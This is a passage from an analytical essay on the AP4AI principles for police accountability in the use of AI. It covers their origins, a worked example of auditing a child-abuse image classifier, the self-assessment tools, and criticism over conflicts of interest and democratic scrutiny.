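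|---|---|---|
| Legality | Police use of AI complies fully with the law | Lawfulness |
| Universality | Others can monitor and assess every aspect of that use, without exception | Completeness |
| Pluralism | Every group involved in the use or affected by it has a voice in assessing it | Inclusivity |
| Transparency | Those who judge the police can easily get all the information they need | Transparency |
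| Independence | Those who monitor police and enforce consequences are totally independent of the police and of the AI's designers | Impartiality |
| Commitment to robust evidence | Police provide evidence strong enough for others to judge their AI use with confidence | Proof |
| Enforceability and redress | Someone can compel police to comply with all requests to improve their AI practices | Enforceability and redress |
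| Compellability | Someone can compel police to give access to the information, systems and people needed to judge their AI use | Compellability |
| Explainability | Police can fully explain their AI practices, systems and decisions to the public and oversight bodies | Explainability |
| Constructiveness | Police and the groups that assess them always deal with each other constructively | Constructiveness |
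| Conduct | Every police use of AI strictly follows professional standards | Conduct |
| Learning organisation | Police keep changing their AI practices as they learn | Learning |

Most of these principles concern how people outside the police find out what a force did with AI and act on what they learn. Legality and conduct are standards those people can apply, while constructiveness and learning are closer to attitudes.

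### What part the citizens played

Accounts of where the principles came from differ. In its case study, Sheffield Hallam University says that CENTRIC and Europol designed them by combining results from the citizen consultation, and calls the framework "citizen-centric" and "expertly validated". In *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023), a note to national delegations, the presidency of the Council of the EU instead wrote that security practitioners developed and verified the principles and that the consultation of citizens validated them.

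When the framework was launched, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the project had developed it in consultation with experts. The magazine cited the survey only as evidence of public support. In 2022, the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security listed research, experts and the survey together, without saying what each had contributed. CENTRIC's May 2025 guidance for British police credits the twelve principles to work with police practitioners and legal, ethics and industry experts, but does not credit the citizens surveyed.

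Citizens could have influenced the principles, because the project had at least some survey answers before it published them. The Framework Blueprint of 2022 contained both the principles and the first survey results. But none of these accounts links a principle to a survey answer, reports that citizens ranked the twelve, or names a principle that the project added, dropped or reworded because of what citizens said.

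Citizens may still have endorsed the principles individually. The slides define them in short, absolute phrases that would fit easily into a questionnaire, such as police being "continually willing to change". If CENTRIC asked people to rate these phrases, the presidency's word "validated" would be fair. But the test would be fairly easy to pass, since few people would object to police obeying the law or learning from experience. Asking respondents which three principles they would keep would have revealed more.

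Specialists probably supplied most of the content of the principles, and citizens supported it. Few people would volunteer the word "compellability" in a survey. Still, some of the ideas occur to people without prompting. Besides the independent monitor already mentioned, participants in the AIDA interviews proposed punitive rules against misuse to Ezzeddine and colleagues. One Greek participant wanted citizens involved in the research behind a system, which is close to the principle of pluralism. These interviews were not part of AP4AI, but they suggest that the experts' ideas were not foreign to the public.

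### From public demand to police duties

The project's case for the principles can be put as a short argument:

1. The public wants police to be accountable for their use of AI.
2. Police can be accountable for it only if they meet the twelve conditions.
3. Police should therefore meet the twelve conditions.

The survey supports the claim about what the public wants, since over 90% of respondents agreed with it. It can't establish what accountability requires, because that depends on what the word means and how oversight works in practice. People who have investigated a police force or tried to get documents from one are better placed to judge that.

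Expert judgement supports some of the twelve principles more strongly than others. If accountability means justification, monitoring and enforcement, as CENTRIC defines it, then compellability and enforceability follow almost directly, because a monitor must be able to obtain evidence and the force must not be able to ignore its findings. Constructiveness is much harder to derive from this definition, since a hostile auditor with strong legal powers could hold a force to account very well, and some forces may need one.

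The argument also assumes that police should do what the public wants. That is reasonable for most purposes, since CENTRIC's guidance appeals to a model of policing "based on consent". But police should be accountable whether or not the public wants them to be. If 90% of people had said that police need not explain themselves, a force would still owe an explanation to a man it had wrongly arrested.

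Michael O'Flaherty, then director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), gave a reason of this kind at the Innovation Hub's 2022 event. He said that any limit on fundamental rights has to respect legality, necessity and proportionality, and that oversight authorities help ensure this. On that view, the survey adds democratic support to duties that police already have. It would matter more for choices that rights leave open, such as which groups should sit on an oversight panel, but answers to a general question about accountability give little information about those choices.

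### A tool that looks for abused children

Europol wrote in Police Chief Magazine in 2024 that it planned to train an AI model on real data from investigations to classify child sexual abuse material. The volume of this material is growing rapidly, and examining it by hand is slow and distressing for the experts who do it.

Suppose a national police force runs such a model on the phones and computers it seizes. The model scores every image, and analysts look only at those that score above a threshold. The model can miss a picture of an abused child or flag an innocent picture, such as a father's photograph of his daughter in a paddling pool.

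**Independence.** The slides rule out both police and designers as monitors, so the force could not monitor itself, and Europol could not be the monitor if it had trained the model. A data protection authority or an inspectorate might be suitable if it had staff able to test software and took no money from the supplier. The force would also need some internal review. CENTRIC's guidance on this is less strict than the slides, acknowledging that complete independence inside an organisation is "almost impossible". It asks that reviewers have, wherever practicable, a degree of independence from the managers who buy and run the tool.

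**Compellability.** The monitor would need more than the force's own reports. Suppose the force seizes 100,000 images, of which 200 show abuse, and the software flags 1,000, including 190 of the 200. Analysts who check the flagged images will find that 81% were false alarms, but they won't know that the software missed 10 images of abuse, because nobody opened the other 99,000 images.

Checking a sample of the unopened images would probably not help, because a random 1,000 would contain none of the missed images about nine times out of ten. The monitor would do better to run the software on a large set of images that experts have already classified and count how many it misses. To do that, the monitor needs access to the system itself, legal authority to handle the images, and a chance to question whoever chose the threshold.

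CENTRIC's guidance says that contracts and data-sharing agreements should support this kind of access, so that oversight bodies do not have to go to court to get it. The force would therefore have to agree access before buying the tool, because a supplier that treats its model as a trade secret has little reason to open it up after the sale.

**Enforceability and redress.** If the tests showed that the software missed too many children, the monitor should be able to make the force lower the threshold, retrain the model or stop using it. Although the principle's name includes redress, the slides define it only as a power to make police improve their practices, which offers nothing to a person the tool has already harmed. CENTRIC's guidance also calls for mechanisms that give people "an effective remedy", including routes for complaint and challenge.

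For the father, a remedy might mean getting his devices back, having the suspicion removed from police records, and receiving compensation if officers had arrested him. He could challenge the software only if someone told him it had played a part. A child whose picture the software missed is in a worse position, because she will never know there was anything to complain about. Her remedy is for the force to fix the fault and search its old seizures again, and only the monitor is likely to insist on that.

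### From principles to software

In September 2022 the project planned to turn the principles into a mobile app. On 23 March 2023 it instead released a web-based self-assessment tool, which CENTRIC and Europol announced to the roughly 90 people at the Commission's workshop in Brussels. The tool was still in beta and free to law enforcement agencies, and national experts were testing it at Europol workshops. That May the Council's presidency asked member states whether they agreed that police and justice authorities could use AP4AI as a "common standard self-assessment tool". The question was for discussion and did not commit anyone to using the tool.

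According to Sheffield Hallam's case study, a force that meets the twelve principles through the tool receives an AI Accountability Agreement, which it can show to others as evidence of compliance. The university mentions no outside body that checks the force's answers or signs the Agreement. Self-assessment is still useful, because a force working through the questions about the image-sorting tool might discover that its contract gives no access to the model, and fix this before using the tool. But an Agreement based on a force's own answers is weak evidence for people who doubt the force, and they are the people accountability most needs to satisfy.

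The Compliance Checker for AI (CC4AI) has a narrower purpose, which is to take users step by step through the requirements of the EU's AI Act for systems they have or plan to build or buy. In April 2024 Europol said that police, research agencies and EU-funded projects were evaluating it. The AI Act overlaps with several of the twelve principles, for example on documentation and human oversight, but a force could comply with it without meeting all twelve, for instance if it had no monitor totally independent of the police.

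In the United Kingdom, CENTRIC's AIPAS project incorporated the principles into its May 2025 guidance. The guidance organises them under eight practical themes, such as data, risk, and oversight and redress, which closely follow the eight on AP4AI's slides. Some of its wording is softer than AP4AI's. AP4AI called for all the information needed to judge police AI to be "easily and fully accessible", whereas the guidance makes transparency subject to "operational sensitivities". Some exception makes sense, since a force could hardly publish the details of a live covert operation, but someone other than the force should decide how broad the exception is.

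The 2025 UK survey cannot have shaped this guidance much, because CENTRIC was still collecting answers when the guidance came out. Bayerl has also presented a web application for British police that records time-stamped changes, links to supporting documents, and produces reports for boards and, "where appropriate", the public.

The work still had a place within an EU body at the end of 2025. The summary of the *Annual report 2025* (2026), from the network of EU justice and home affairs (JHA) agencies, lists artificial intelligence among the Innovation Hub's five areas of work. The practical results it highlights are a tool for checking biometric quality, a training platform for decryption and trials of defences against drones, and they do not include AP4AI or CC4AI. This omission is at most a hint about priorities, since a summary leaves out a great deal.

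British forces can also choose other frameworks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing in the Age of General-Purpose AI*, a July 2026 paper that draws its lessons from policing, cites a covenant on AI in policing and a responsible AI checklist that the National Police Chiefs' Council helped to produce. CENTRIC built its guidance to support the covenant, so a force may well follow the covenant without using the guidance.

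No police force appears to have published a completed AP4AI assessment or an AI Accountability Agreement, though some may have used the tools privately. Bayerl, writing about the British project in *AI Accountability in Policing and Security (AIPAS)*, says that many of its conversations and findings are security-sensitive and so restricted. But a force could publish the name of a tool, the date of its assessment and the main faults it found without exposing an investigation. Until some do, outsiders cannot tell whether the principles have ever led a force to stop or change a use of AI.

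### Who wrote the rules

CENTRIC and Europol ran the survey, wrote the principles and built the tools, and Europol wants to use more AI itself. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* describes an "ambitious but secretive" AI development programme at the agency, which critics see as a data grab. In September 2026, Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* reported on plans to give Europol unprecedented access to personal data from cross-border investigations. According to Sheffield Hallam's case study, AP4AI "intends to remove the stigma behind AI Policing". An organisation with that aim has a reason to ask the public questions that are easy to agree with and to write rules that police will accept.

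The project says it consulted widely, including with citizens and specialists in fundamental rights. A plan for the Innovation Hub from the Council of the EU (2024) credits FRA and four other EU agencies with "contributions and validation". Involving a rights agency is a safeguard, because it can spot missing protections and risks its reputation if it approves a bad framework. But those who seek advice still decide how to use it, and citizens who fill in a questionnaire do not choose its questions.

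The principles call for total independence and scrutiny "without exception", which is stricter than many forces would choose, so they do not look as if they were written to favour the police. The conflict of interest is more serious at the next stage, when a force grades itself with a tool that a police agency helped to build. Publishing the questionnaire and full results, and letting an outside body check a sample of the assessments, would answer much of the objection.

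Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, has complained more broadly about how EU bodies develop AI for policing and borders. Its 2025 publication *Building the infrastructure* named AP4AI and CC4AI among the Innovation Hub's projects. It criticised the lack of democratic scrutiny of the bodies involved, but not the survey. Statewatch had to file access requests to obtain presentations from the Hub's AI group, and it found that another EU agency had planned an AI centre of excellence on the basis of three workshops with the Commission.

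In Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny*, the researcher Romain Lanneau objected that exceptions in the AI Act will leave police forces to "self-assess the legality of their experiments" with highly intrusive technologies. A better checklist would help an honest force do this well, but the force would still be judging itself. Consulting 6,000 people also does not address the complaint about democratic scrutiny, because answering a survey does not give anyone the power to question Europol's officials or see the minutes of their meetings.
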